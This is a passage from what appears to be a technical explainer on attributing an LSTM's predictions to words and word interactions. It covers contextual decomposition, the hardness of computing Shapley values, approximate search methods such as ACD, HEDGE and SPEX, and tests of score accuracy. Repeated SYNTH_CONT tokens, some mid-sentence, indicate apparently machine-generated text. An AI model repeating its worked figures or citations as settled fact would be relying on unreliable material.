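The interactions of all sets add up to $V$ for the full sentence. Splitting each interaction equally among its words and adding up each word's shares gives the Shapley values.

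Computing every interaction in a $T$-word sentence takes $2^T$ forward passes, one for each subset of words that can be blanked out. At a million passes per second, a 40-word sentence would take about 13 days and a 60-word sentence would take over 36,000 years.

The number of sets is the same as in the merged trace, but the quantities are different. Take the LSTM from the previous section whose gates are all fixed at 1, and let three words each add 0.8 to its memory. The cell state is a sum of three terms with one word each. A trace finds no cross-terms between words, and the final tanh gives each word a third of tanh(2.4) = 0.984, or 0.328. Masking gives quite another picture:

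| Word sets | Number of sets | Interaction of each |
|---|---|---|
| single words | 3 | 0.664 |
| pairs | 3 | −0.406 |
| all three words | 1 | 0.211 |

These also add up to 0.984. Masking treats the flattening of the tanh as an interaction, whereas linearisation spreads it over the individual words.

The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose "not" closes the gate on "good" in one hidden unit and opens it by the same amount in another, and the effects cancel in the logit. A trace lists both cross-terms, but the masked interaction is zero because the output doesn't change.

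The better definition depends on the question. Masked interactions don't depend on how an activation function is divided, and a pair's interaction doesn't change with the rest of the sentence, since every other word is blank. But like occlusion, they depend on running the network on sentences with blanked words. A trace uses only the run on the original sentence and shows the path of each effect.

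Chen and colleagues avoid the $2^T$ passes by designing a new kind of network. Each of its hidden units is active only if all the inputs it depends on are present, so one forward pass yields the exact Shapley values. This approach doesn't help with an LSTM that is already trained.

### Proofs that one number can be hard to compute

A summary of a large number of sets can still be easy to compute. Multiplying out $(1 + a_1)(1 + a_2)\cdots(1 + a_T)$ gives $2^T$ terms, but their sum takes only $T$ additions and $T - 1$ multiplications if the product is left factored. A Shapley value is also a single number summarising $2^T$ masked outputs, so it might have a similar shortcut.

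In complexity theory, an algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many that people have tried for decades to solve quickly. The class coNP consists of yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers are quick to check. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

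Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, prove that computing even one Shapley value is NP-hard for a simple kind of recurrent network. The network reads a string of symbols and updates its hidden state by

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + v_{x_t}),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It accepts the string if a weighted sum of the final hidden state is at least zero. In this version of the Shapley value, random symbols take the place of absent ones, each drawn independently of the others.

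The proof starts from the closest string problem, which is NP-hard. Given several strings of the same length and a number $k$, the task is to decide whether some string differs from each of them in at most $k$ places. For 0000, 0011 and 1100 with $k = 2$, the string 0000 works. With $k = 1$ no string works, because 0011 and 1100 differ in all four places.

Marzouk and colleagues build a recurrent network that accepts exactly the strings that solve the problem. For each given string, a chain of units, one per symbol, keeps a running count of the mismatches. The last unit subtracts the limit $k$, and the ReLU sets any negative result to zero, which leaves the number of mismatches above the limit. The network sums these excesses and accepts if the total is below one half, which happens only if all of them are zero.

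Deciding whether this network accepts anything is therefore as hard as the closest string problem. The last step uses the fact that the Shapley values of all the positions in a string $x$ add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - P(f = 1),$$

where $f(x)$ is 1 if the network accepts $x$ and 0 if not, and $P(f = 1)$ is the proportion of all strings that it accepts. One run of the network gives $f(x)$. A quick algorithm for a single Shapley value, used once per position, would give the sum, and with it the proportion of accepted strings. If that proportion is above zero, the closest string problem has a solution.

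#### Blanks instead of random words

Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing Shapley values for the same kind of network is coNP-hard even when a fixed blank replaces absent words, as in the values worked out by hand for "not good". Using a fixed blank ought to be easier than averaging over random replacements.

The proof uses weighted voting. Each voter has a number of votes, and a motion passes if the votes in favour reach a quota. If three voters have 4, 4 and 1 votes, the third never affects the result when the quota is 8, but a quota of 9 requires all three. Deciding whether a given voter never matters is known to be coNP-complete. A recurrent network can read the voters one at a time, keep a running total and compare it with the quota at the end. A voter's Shapley value in this network is zero if the voter never matters and positive otherwise.

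The same idea works with a single sigmoid, and this case bears directly on CD. Let the sigmoid's inputs be the votes, let its bias be the negative of the quota plus one half, and multiply everything by a large number. The sigmoid is then almost 0 below the quota and almost 1 at or above it. A voter who never matters gets a tiny share, and any other voter gets a larger one. Unless P = coNP, there is no polynomial-time algorithm for computing such shares exactly. (The printed proof overstates the smallest possible jump of the sigmoid slightly, but a somewhat steeper sigmoid repairs it.)

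When the bias comes first, as in CD's published code, an input's share of a gate is its Shapley value. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020), Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues had already proved a related result for logistic regression. They showed that computing its Shapley values is #P-hard when absent inputs are replaced at random. Logistic regression's prediction is also the sigmoid of a weighted sum, so a general shortcut for dividing a gate exactly among thousands of terms is unlikely to exist.

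The problem is only hard when the inputs are very large or very precise. If all the votes are small whole numbers, a program can quickly compute the exact shares by counting how many groups of each size reach each total.

### Models with a shortcut

Some sequence models do allow quick exact answers. A weighted automaton keeps a vector as its state and multiplies it by a matrix for each symbol it reads. For a string $w$, its output is

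$$f(w) = \alpha^{\top} A_{w_1} A_{w_2} \cdots A_{w_T}\, \beta,$$

where the vectors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed. If $A_\square$ is the matrix for a blank, the sum of the outputs over all $2^T$ ways of blanking the string is

$$\alpha^{\top} (A_{w_1} + A_\square)(A_{w_2} + A_\square) \cdots (A_{w_T} + A_\square)\, \beta.$$

The calculation takes one pass. A Shapley value weights each masked string according to the number of symbols present, so the calculation keeps a separate total for each of the $T + 1$ possible numbers. Marzouk and colleagues give a full algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the length of the string and the size of the automaton. It also covers linear regression and decision trees, which they convert into automata.

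This shortcut doesn't work for an LSTM, for two reasons. First, the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs, so one pass can't carry the total of many masked runs. Second, even without activation functions, an LSTM multiplies gates by content, and both depend on the previous state, whereas the automaton's matrices depend only on the current symbol.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, October 2025) extended the set of easy cases. A tensor network stores a huge table of numbers as many small tables joined by sums. Computing Shapley values for tensor networks is #P-hard in general. If the small tables form a chain, however, the computation takes polynomial time and is easy to spread over many processors. This case includes recurrent networks without activation functions.

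The same paper examines binarised networks, in which all weights and activations are −1 or +1. The problem stays hard even with a single hidden layer, but it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of units per layer is limited. The limited-width case is closer to a recurrent network, which resembles a very deep but narrow network when it reads a long sentence. However, the running time includes a factor of $R^W$, where $W$ is the width and $R$ measures how many matching inputs a unit needs before it switches on. With a width of 168, this factor is about 3.7 × 10⁵⁰ even if $R$ is only 2. The result also doesn't directly cover LSTMs, because their states are not limited to two values.

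Hasegawa and Okada (2025), in *Interaction Tensor SHAP*, prove matching results for the Shapley–Taylor interaction index. Computing the index for interactions of a fixed size is #P-hard on general tensor networks but easy on chains. They conclude that the difficulty comes from how a model represents its function, not from the index's definition, even though that definition has exponentially many terms.

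### Pairs are about as hard as single words

Computing the interaction between one given pair of words is not much harder than computing the score of one word. This follows from a proof by Van den Broeck and colleagues that, if the inputs are independent, Shapley values are exactly as hard to compute as a model's average output.

In terms of blanked words, the argument runs roughly as follows. Keep each word with probability $p$ and blank it otherwise. The average output is

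$$E(p) = \sum_{k=0}^{T} p^k (1-p)^{T-k}\, V_k,$$

where $V_k$ is the sum of the outputs over all masked sentences with exactly $k$ words left. Computing $E(p)$ for $T + 1$ different values of $p$ gives $T + 1$ linear equations, and solving them gives every $V_k$. Doing this once with a given word always present and once with it always absent provides all that its Shapley value requires.

Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025), in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, extend the argument to interactions with a polynomial in two variables. A broad family of interaction indices, whose weights depend only on the sizes of the sets, can be computed in polynomial time if and only if average outputs can. They also find that some indices take less computation than others. The Banzhaf value, which gives all masked sentences equal weight, can be computed from just two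 averages per word.

The rapid growth in the number of interactions is a separate problem from the difficulty of tracing any one of them. If tracing each interaction took one second, the 780 pairs in a 40-word sentence would take 13 minutes, while all the possible sets of words would take about 35,000 years.

### How far the theorems reach

None of these theorems is about the cross-terms of an LSTM. The recurrent networks in the NP-hardness and coNP-hardness proofs have ReLU units and a yes-or-no output, while CD explains a logit that can take any value. The proofs also concern Shapley values, which CD uses only inside activation functions. The single-sigmoid result is the closest to the LSTM case, since a gate is a sigmoid of a sum. The counts of terms and word sets are more certain, because they follow from the LSTM equations and don't depend on any assumption about P and NP.

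This kind of hardness also describes the worst case as problems grow. In the closest string proof, the network grows with the problem, with $n + 1$ units for every string of length $n$. A network with 168 units has room for eight strings of 20 symbols, a problem that a computer can solve in moments by trying all 1,048,576 candidates.

The proofs depend on exact answers too. A network that reads 40 binary symbols might accept only one string out of 1.1 trillion, and the reduction works only if the Shapley values are accurate enough to reveal that string. In the single-sigmoid proof with 40 inputs, the threshold between a voter who matters and one who doesn't is about one part in 2.8 trillion. Finding out whether "not" contributed −0.3 or −0.1 to a logit requires far less precision. Average outputs are hard to compute exactly, but they can be estimated by running the network on a random sample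 of masked sentences.

A small relative error is harder to guarantee. An algorithm that was always within 10% of the right answer would have to return zero for a voter who never matters and a positive number for everyone else, so it would solve the voting problem. Guarantees on the absolute error, or upper and lower bounds, are more realistic. *Verified SHAP* (2026) pursues provable bounds of this kind for neural networks.

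Better estimates don't reduce the number of interactions, though. Even a method that estimated each one instantly would have to store 1.1 trillion results for a 40-word sentence, more than anyone could read.

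## Approximations that make the search for interactions affordable

A 40-word sentence has 1.1 trillion possible sets of words, so every practical method skips nearly all of them. Some skip pairs of words that aren't next to each other, for example, and others skip any set of more than two words. Which sets a method can reasonably skip depends on what the user wants to know.

A small LSTM reading "not very good" shows what each approximation loses. It has one hidden unit, and its forget and output gates stay at 1. "Not", "very" and "good" add −0.2, 0.1 and 1 to the sum inside the candidate. The input gate depends only on the previous hidden state, with a weight of 50, and the output weight for the positive class is 10. "Very" leaves a slightly positive state, which opens the gate on "good", while "not" leaves a negative state, which closes it. CD's original rule gives these scores towards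 the positive class:

| Words in focus | CD score |
|---|---|
| not | −0.984 |
| very | 0.495 |
| good | 3.560 |
| not very | −0.977 |
| very good | 5.182 |
| not … good | −0.962 |
| not very good | −0.920 |

(As before, rounding may affect the last digit.)

### Two parts at every step

CD itself approximates the full trace. It merges everything outside the phrase, so one run can't show which outside word interacted with the phrase.

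When "good" is in focus, the outside part is −0.920 − 3.560 = −4.480. This total does not show two interactions that have opposite signs. Subtracting the scores in the table gives −3.538 for "not" and "good" and +1.127 for "very" and "good".

Finding how one word in a 40-word sentence interacts with each of the others takes 79 passes, 40 for the single words and 39 for the pairs. Covering every pair in the sentence takes 820 passes.

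Screening the words first can reduce that number. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) ranks a model's inputs by how strongly each interacts with all the others combined, then tests pairs only among the top 12. The method doesn't use CD, but the screening is easy to adapt to it. A word's interaction with the rest of the sentence is the score of the whole sentence minus the sum of the word's score and the score of all the other words together. For 40 words, that takes 80 passes, and the 66 pairs among the top 12 words bring the total to 146.

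The screen can miss a word whose interactions cancel each other. In the example, the interaction with the other words is −5.118 for "not" and −3.503 for "good", but only −0.452 for "very". "Very" strengthens "good", but "not" undoes this, so "very" ranks last despite its interaction of 1.127 with "good".

### Unbroken phrases only

A 40-word sentence has 820 contiguous phrases, including single words. Scoring them all gives the interaction between any two adjacent phrases, which is the score of the combined phrase minus the scores of its two parts. This yields 10,660 interactions without running the network again.

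This leaves out most of the word pairs, because only 39 of the 780 are adjacent. In "not very good", the phrase scores give an interaction of −5.118 between "not" and "very good", but this includes the effect of "not" on "very" and an effect that needs all three words. The phrase scores don't separately give the −3.538 between "not" and "good". The problem gets worse over longer distances, since a phrase that contains both "either" and "or" also contains everything between them.

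People restrict the search to unbroken phrases because these are fewer and easier to read, although CD's equations also allow the selected words to have gaps between them.

### Growing phrases from single words

Even 820 scores are too many to show a reader. Singh and colleagues therefore designed agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which searches for a small number of phrases worth displaying and arranges them in a hierarchy. It works as follows:

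1. Compute the CD score of every word and put the words in a queue, ranked by score.
2. Take out the groups at or near the top and add them to the hierarchy. A parameter $k$ sets how near, and Singh and colleagues use 90 for text.
3. For each group taken out, form new candidates by adding the word just before it or the word just after it.
4. Put each candidate in the queue, ranked by its own score minus the score of the group it came from.
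5. Repeat from step 2 until every word has been selected.

In the example, "good" has the largest score and comes out first. Its only neighbour is "very", so the candidate is "very good", with a priority of 5.182 − 3.560 = 1.621. This is larger than the scores of the two words still in the queue, so "very good" comes out next. Adding "not" then changes the score by −0.920 − 5.182 = −6.102. If the queue ranks scores by absolute value, "not very good" comes out third and the search ends. The resulting hierarchy contains a positive word, a more positive phrase and a negation of that phrase, which matches Singh and colleagues' illustration for the same three words.

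The priority in step 4 differs slightly from the interaction score in earlier sections because it subtracts the original group's score but not the added word's. Of the 1.621 for "very good", 0.495 comes from "very" alone and 1.127 from the interaction. A strongly positive neighbour can therefore join a phrase without interacting with it.

If the search grows a single phrase to cover a whole 40-word sentence, it needs at most 117 CD passes. Growing several phrases at once takes more, up to a maximum of 820.

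#### What a greedy search can miss

ACD searches greedily, taking the best-looking step each time without going back. It starts with words that score highly alone, so it can miss words that matter only in combination, such as "couldn't" and "stop", which barely affected BERT separately. Both words would start near the bottom of the queue. Before reaching them, the search may already have merged them into other phrases with higher-scoring neighbours. Because it stops once every word has been selected, it might never score the pair on its own.

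The search can also miss interactions between words that are far apart. Groups grow by one adjacent word at a time, so two separated words can join the same group only after the search has added every word between them, and it may not add those words if they contribute little.

#### The experiments with people

Singh and colleagues tested ACD on eleven graduate students who had each taken a class in machine learning. The students saw explanations from ACD, plain CD, integrated gradients and occlusion for an LSTM for film reviews and two image networks, one for handwritten digits and one for photographs. The image networks needed additional CD rules.

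In one task, students had to identify the more accurate of two models. The worse model was a copy of the better one with some of its weights shuffled, which lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each question used two predictions, one that only the first model got right and one that only the second got right, so students couldn't choose the model with more correct answers. Every student made three comparisons for each combination of method and kind of data, 36 in all.

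On film reviews, students beat chance only with ACD and CD. ACD was significantly better than integrated gradients and occlusion but not significantly better than CD. On photographs, students beat chance only with ACD, though its advantages over the other methods had p-values between 0.07 and 0.15. On digits, the methods performed about equally.

In the other task, students ranked the four explanations of a prediction by how much each increased trust in the model. ACD ranked significantly higher than every other method on reviews and photographs, averaging 3.5 out of 4 on photographs. On digits, it ranked significantly higher than occlusion only.

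For LSTMs, the important comparison is between ACD and CD, because both use the same scores and only ACD adds the search. The experiment gives no good evidence that the hierarchy helped students pick the better LSTM, though with 33 judgements per method it may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The trust results are harder to interpret because all the predictions in that task were correct ones from the better model, so students had no chance to overtrust a wrong one.

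Singh and colleagues also show how the hierarchy can locate an error. Their LSTM wrongly classified a review as positive. It sensibly gave a positive score to "a great ensemble cast" and a negative one to a later phrase about failing to raise the film above the ordinary. The sentiment went wrong only when the two phrases were combined, which a list of word scores wouldn't show.

### Splitting from the top

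Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, search in the opposite direction. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts a span in two where the interaction between the parts is lowest. Reducing a 40-word sentence to single words takes 39 cuts.

HEDGE measures the interaction at a possible cut with the Shapley interaction index instead of CD. It calculates the index from the model's outputs when padding replaces some of the spans. To limit the computation, it considers only nearby spans as context (two in the experiments), so each cut needs at most 16 masked runs. The whole procedure evaluates 780 possible cuts, which takes at most 12,480 runs.

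HEDGE splits the text where the interaction score is lowest, rather than where it is closest to zero. It therefore separates two halves with a strongly negative interaction before two that don't interact. The scores are for the predicted class, so a word that opposes the prediction may be split off early.

Chen, Zheng and Ji compared HEDGE with ACD on the same LSTMs. In one test, they took the phrase each method ranked most important, scattered its words at random through the rest of the review and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. The average fall was slightly larger for HEDGE, at 0.020 against 0.015 for ACD on short reviews and 0.050 against 0.038 on long ones.

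In another test, nine crowdworkers used the top-scoring word or phrase from each of 100 reviews to guess the LSTM's prediction. They guessed correctly for 89% of reviews with HEDGE, 68% with ACD, and 82% with the simpler method of blanking one word at a time.

That result is evidence against using ACD to pick one short phrase, but it doesn't show that splitting is better than merging, because the two methods also score phrases differently. HEDGE scores a span by feeding only that span to the model. Its top phrase therefore produces the predicted class without any context, which is nearly what the crowdworkers had to judge.

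A fairer comparison uses HEDGE's interaction score for both merging and splitting. Chen, Zheng and Ji say that merging performed worse, and they illustrate this with "a waste of good performance". Merging joined "waste" and "good" only at the last step, while splitting kept "waste of good" together for longer. They suggest that merging does worse because it starts with single words and estimates interactions among many small pieces, where the errors are larger, and then builds on those errors. Their explanation is plausible, though one example isn't much evidence for it.

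Both searches are limited to unbroken phrases. *PE* (2024) criticises HEDGE for this and notes that a later greedy method by Ju and colleagues removes the restriction but is slow.

### Limiting the number of words that interact

Another approach allows gaps between the words in a set but limits the set's size. For 40 words, raising the limit from two words to three increases the number of CD passes from 820 to 10,700.

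Stopping at pairs can give an explanation the wrong sign. In "not very good", the three word scores and the three pair interactions add up to +0.172, but the network's output is −0.920. The missing −1.092 comes from the interaction of all three words, in which "not" prevents "very" from strengthening "good".

#### Finding a few large interactions without listing them all

Larger sets are affordable if only a few of them matter. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use this assumption to search among all sets of words at once. Their method treats the model as a black box and measures its output $f(S)$ when only some words are visible. It writes that output as a sum with one coefficient per set of words:

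$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

Here $S$ is the set of masked words, and the sign depends on whether an odd or even number of the words in $T$ are masked. In the earlier one-unit LSTM, masking gave an interaction of −0.275 for "not good". The coefficient for the pair is a quarter of that, −0.069.

SPEX finds the large coefficients in three stages.

First, it runs the model on 256 masks chosen according to a random pattern. Transforming the results gives 256 totals, each the sum of the coefficients of many sets. If only a few coefficients are large, most totals contain no more than one of them.

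A total doesn't show which set its large coefficient belongs to, so SPEX repeats the 256 runs with a known group of words switched in every mask. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched words. After enough repetitions with different groups, the sequence of sign changes identifies the set. The small coefficients in each total can flip some of the signs, so Kang and colleagues choose the groups using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal.

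Finally, SPEX does all of this with three different random patterns. Once it identifies a coefficient in one pattern, it subtracts that coefficient from the totals in the others. A total that had two large coefficients may then have only one, which SPEX can then identify. It repeats this process until it finds no more.

For a 40-word input, the method uses 3 × 256 totals with 36 runs each, or 27,648 runs, about as many as switching one word at a time would need. It saves runs on longer texts, since an input of nearly 2,000 words takes only 43,008.

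#### How accurate the result is

Kang and colleagues check an explanation by predicting the model's output for 10,000 new random masks. They report $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average output. For inputs of 32 to 63 words or sentences, the results were:

| Task and model | One score per input (best) | All singles and pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
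| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Questions about several articles, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Pairs account for most of the improvement over individual scores. At this length, SPEX's more elaborate search adds little, and it does slightly worse on the third task. SPEX is more useful where listing all pairs takes too much computation. On reviews of over 1,000 words, it reached 0.71, compared with 0.59 for individual scores.

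A high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee that an explanation contains the interaction a user cares about. For "not good" in the earlier LSTM, the four masked outputs were 0, −0.188, 0.506 and 0.043. The best explanation with one score per word has an $R^2$ of 0.93, even though it leaves out the negation. It predicts 0.112 for the full phrase instead of 0.043.

A method can also find the correct interactions but predict poorly. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) built a test system with 64 components and known interactions. A method restricted to pairs found the correct pairs, but its predictions had an $R^2$ of only 0.36 in one setting and 0.60 in another.

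#### Fewer runs with a stronger assumption

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that large interactions contain smaller ones. For example, if "not", "very" and "good" interact strongly as a group, some of the pairs and single words among them should also have large coefficients. They checked this in 20 examples each from a film-review task and an image-captioning task by removing one input at a time from the sets with the largest coefficients. The smaller set also had one of the largest coefficients over 80% of the time.

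ProxySPEX masks words at random and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Each of these small decision trees corrects the errors of the ones before it. A tree that splits on "not" and then on "good" represents an interaction between them, but it usually makes the second split only after the first has proved useful. The method therefore relies on the assumption that interacting words also have effects of their own. It then extracts the coefficients from the trees, and about 200 are enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

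For $n$ inputs, Butler and colleagues use between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ runs. That would be about 430 to 1,700 runs for 40 words, but the film reviews they used were 256 to 512 words long. The trees performed poorly in simulations with ten random five-way interactions and no smaller ones.

#### Using sparse recovery on an LSTM

Neither method relies on anything specific to transformers, so both could run on an LSTM unmodified. They would find interactions by masking words, which can give different results from CD and would make those results depend on the LSTM's output for sentences with blanks.

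It should also be possible to replace $f(S)$ with the CD score of the visible words. Each masked run would become one CD pass on the intact sentence, and ProxySPEX would search for large CD interactions at any distance. This would work only if CD scores also have few large coefficients. The published tests didn't use CD scores, so they aren't evidence either way.

### Are there really only a few interactions?

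The film-review results support the assumption fairly well. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, SPEX reached 0.93 with an average of 150 coefficients. The question-answering results support it less, since much of the variation remained unexplained. SPEX might have missed a few large interactions, or there might be many small ones.

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* measured interactions between pairs of inputs in image, text and other networks, varying how many of the other inputs were visible. Interactions were strong when fewer than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the others were visible, and much weaker in between. The paper uses "order" for the number of visible inputs around a pair, not the number of inputs that interact, so weak middle orders don't mean that three-word or four-word interactions are rare.

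The measure also averages a pair's interaction over all contexts of a given size before taking the absolute value. For a pair in a 40-word sentence, one context contains no other words, one contains all 38, and 35 billion contain 19. Positive and negative interactions in those contexts can cancel, so the average can be small even when interactions in individual contexts are large. None of the networks was recurrent.

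SPEX's random masks leave about half of the words visible, where the average pair interaction is weakest. The interaction is strong again when all the words are visible, as they are in the prediction a user wants explained. An $R^2$ from random masks may therefore be a poor guide to the error on the full sentence, so it makes sense to check that error separately.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how cues in a prompt change a transformer's response. It found almost no interaction between two cues in a strict test that compared both cues, each cue alone and neither. A simpler measure suggested a moderate interaction in most inputs. The two cues together had only about two thirds of the effect expected from adding their separate effects, and between 68% and 85% of samples, depending on the model, showed a smaller effect than expected.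 But the sizes of two changes can fail to add up without any interaction. For example, two equal changes at right angles combine into one that is only 71% of the sum of their sizes.

Interactions inside a network can be concentrated or spread out. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) studied ten rows of weights in a transformer trained on DNA. Including all 45 pairs of rows substantially improved predictions for new combinations of changes, and the same pair had the largest interaction at both strengths tested. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studied features, which are directions in a network's activity that a separate program has learned to extract, and found that many of them share each neuron in a small language model. Keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 10% of the layer's performance, or 63% when training penalised overlap between features. The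 number of interactions therefore depends partly on how one divides up the network.

None of this shows how many interactions an LSTM has. Assuming that few of them matter is reasonable for short film reviews but risky in general.

### Choosing an approximation

For a 40-word sentence, the main options are:

| Question | Method | Runs | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this phrase contribute? | one CD pass | 1 | which outside words interact with it |
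| Which words interact with this one? | CD on its pairs | 79 | effects that need three or more words |
| Which pairs interact, at any distance? | CD on all pairs | 820 | effects that need three or more words |
| Which phrases should a reader see? | ACD | about 120 to 820 | separated words, and words that are weak alone |
| Where does the text divide into parts? | HEDGE | up to 12,480 | separated words |
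| Which larger sets interact? | ProxySPEX | about 430 to 1,700 | large interactions without smaller ones inside them |

The first four rows count CD passes and the last two count ordinary runs on masked sentences.

At this length, there is little reason to use a shortcut for pairs. An LSTM with a few hundred units can run 820 passes quickly on current hardware, and scoring every pair avoids the mistakes of screening or greedy search. ACD is still useful for deciding what to display. Shortcuts become necessary for longer texts. A 500-word review has 124,750 pairs, but ProxySPEX would need between 9,000 and 36,000 runs.

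If the text contains a negation or an intensifier, the relevant three-word sets are worth scoring by hand, whichever method found them. For "not very good", this takes seven passes and changes the explanation from slightly positive to clearly negative.

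## Checking whether the scores are right

A word's true contribution to a trained LSTM's output is unknown, so CD scores can't be checked against it directly. Researchers have used other tests instead, and CD does best on the weakest of them. They have compared the scores with simpler models and human labels, tried CD on small networks whose correct answers they knew, and deleted words to see what changed.

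### Agreement with simpler models

Logistic regression on a bag of words gives each word one coefficient and adds the coefficients up, so a word's coefficient is its whole contribution. Murdoch and colleagues used these coefficients as their standard for single words. Their linear model classified 83.2% of the treebank's film reviews correctly, not far below the LSTM's 87.2%. They argued that if a linear model is this accurate, an LSTM's word scores should bear some relation to its coefficients. They found these correlations:

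| Method | Film reviews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |
| Occlusion | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 |

CD came first on film reviews, slightly ahead of integrated gradients, and second on Yelp reviews, behind cell decomposition. Integrated gradients performed this well only after Murdoch and colleagues rescaled its scores for each review and left out about 6% of the Yelp reviews, where numerical problems had made its scores unusable.

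In their 2019 evaluation, Arras and colleagues object that a bag-of-words model ignores word order and context, while an LSTM can use both. The correlation might therefore be low because the LSTM treats a word differently from the bag-of-words model, even if the score is right. A high correlation is also weak evidence, because a method that gave each word its average effect in every sentence would do very well on this test but reveal nothing about the particular sentence.

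### Phrases that disagree with their surroundings

The phrase "used to be my favorite" is negative, although "favorite" has a coefficient in the 93rd percentile. The four older methods scored "favorite" as neutral or very negative in this phrase. CD gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one.

Murdoch and colleagues searched the Yelp reviews for similar cases. They used a logistic regression on short runs of words to find strongly positive or negative phrases, at most five words long, that contained a strong phrase of the opposite kind. With the older methods, the scores of the positive and negative inner phrases had almost the same distribution, while with CD the two distributions were clearly separate.

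They repeated the search with longer phrases in the film reviews, using the treebank's human labels. This time the dissenting phrase made up between one third and two thirds of the review. They measured the separation with the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which here is the largest amount by which the share of positive phrases scoring above some threshold exceeds the share of negative phrases scoring above it. CD reached 0.74, compared with 0.61 for gradient times input, 0.58 for occlusion, 0.33 for integrated gradients and 0 for cell decomposition, which tended to score the negative phrases higher. Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score.

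The ranking differs from the one for single words. Gradient times input, which had the lowest correlations in the single-word test, is second here, and integrated gradients has dropped from second to fourth on the same film reviews. CD is the only method that does well on both tests.

Arras and colleagues extend their objection to the phrase labels, which also ignore the rest of the sentence. Blanking "favorite" in "used to be my favorite" could well make the LSTM's prediction less negative. If so, a negative score correctly describes the word's effect there. CD leaves such effects out of a phrase's score by design, so it has an advantage when scores are compared with the phrase's own sentiment. The result is good evidence that CD can recover what a phrase expresses apart from its context, but much weaker evidence about how the phrase affected the prediction.

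### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

CD's main rival in the later tests is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with an ordinary run of the network and sets the relevance of the chosen class to its logit. It then passes this relevance backwards. For a unit that computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

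The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The bias's share of the relevance stays with the bias. Relevance passes back through an activation function unchanged. Where a gate multiplies some content, all the relevance goes to the content and none to the gate. A word's score is the sum of the relevance assigned to the entries of its vector.

For "not good" in the one-unit LSTM from the section on splitting states, LRP gives −0.190 to "not" and 0.233 to "good". Jumelet and colleagues' version of CD gives almost the same scores, because it also credits the content.

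### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues wanted a task with a known correct score for every input. They trained LSTMs to read a sequence of numbers and either add or subtract two of them. Each input is a two-entry vector. The two relevant numbers appear in one entry and the irrelevant numbers in the other, so the network can tell them apart without a separate marker.

Each LSTM had one hidden unit and 17 trainable weights. Arras and colleagues trained the networks on sequences of 4 to 10 numbers and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14. The numbers could be positive or negative for addition but were all positive for subtraction. They kept 50 networks per task, all with a mean squared error below 0.0001. They measured how well the scores of the two relevant numbers correlated with the numbers themselves, and what share of the total score went to those two positions.

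| Task and method | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number | Share on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: gradient times input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Addition: occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Addition: LRP | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Addition: CD | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Subtraction: gradient times input | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Subtraction: occlusion | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
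| Subtraction: LRP | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Subtraction: CD | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |

All figures are percentages, averaged over the 50 networks. All four methods are nearly perfect on addition. CD and occlusion fail on subtraction, where the second number should have a correlation of −100. Unlike addition, subtraction depends on order, so the LSTM has to store which number came first.

Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because every training input contained two relevant numbers, so blanking one produces an unfamiliar input. They suspect that CD fails because of saturation, where an activation function's input lies on the flat part of its curve.

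#### What the right answer should be

The correct CD scores for subtraction are not obvious. An LSTM processes its input from left to right, so only the earlier input distinguishes the second number from the first. If the first number is missing, the second takes its place. A score that excluded all context therefore couldn't be positive for one number and negative for the other.

A hand-built LSTM with three units illustrates this. A flag unit switches on once a number has arrived. A plus unit stores numbers that arrive while the flag is off, a minus unit stores those that arrive while it is on, and the output is the plus unit's value minus the minus unit's value. If the weights keep the stored numbers on the nearly linear part of tanh, an input of 0.6 followed by 0.8 gives −0.2.

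| Rule | 0.6 (first) | 0.8 (second) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CD | 0.6 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Jumelet and colleagues' rule | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |

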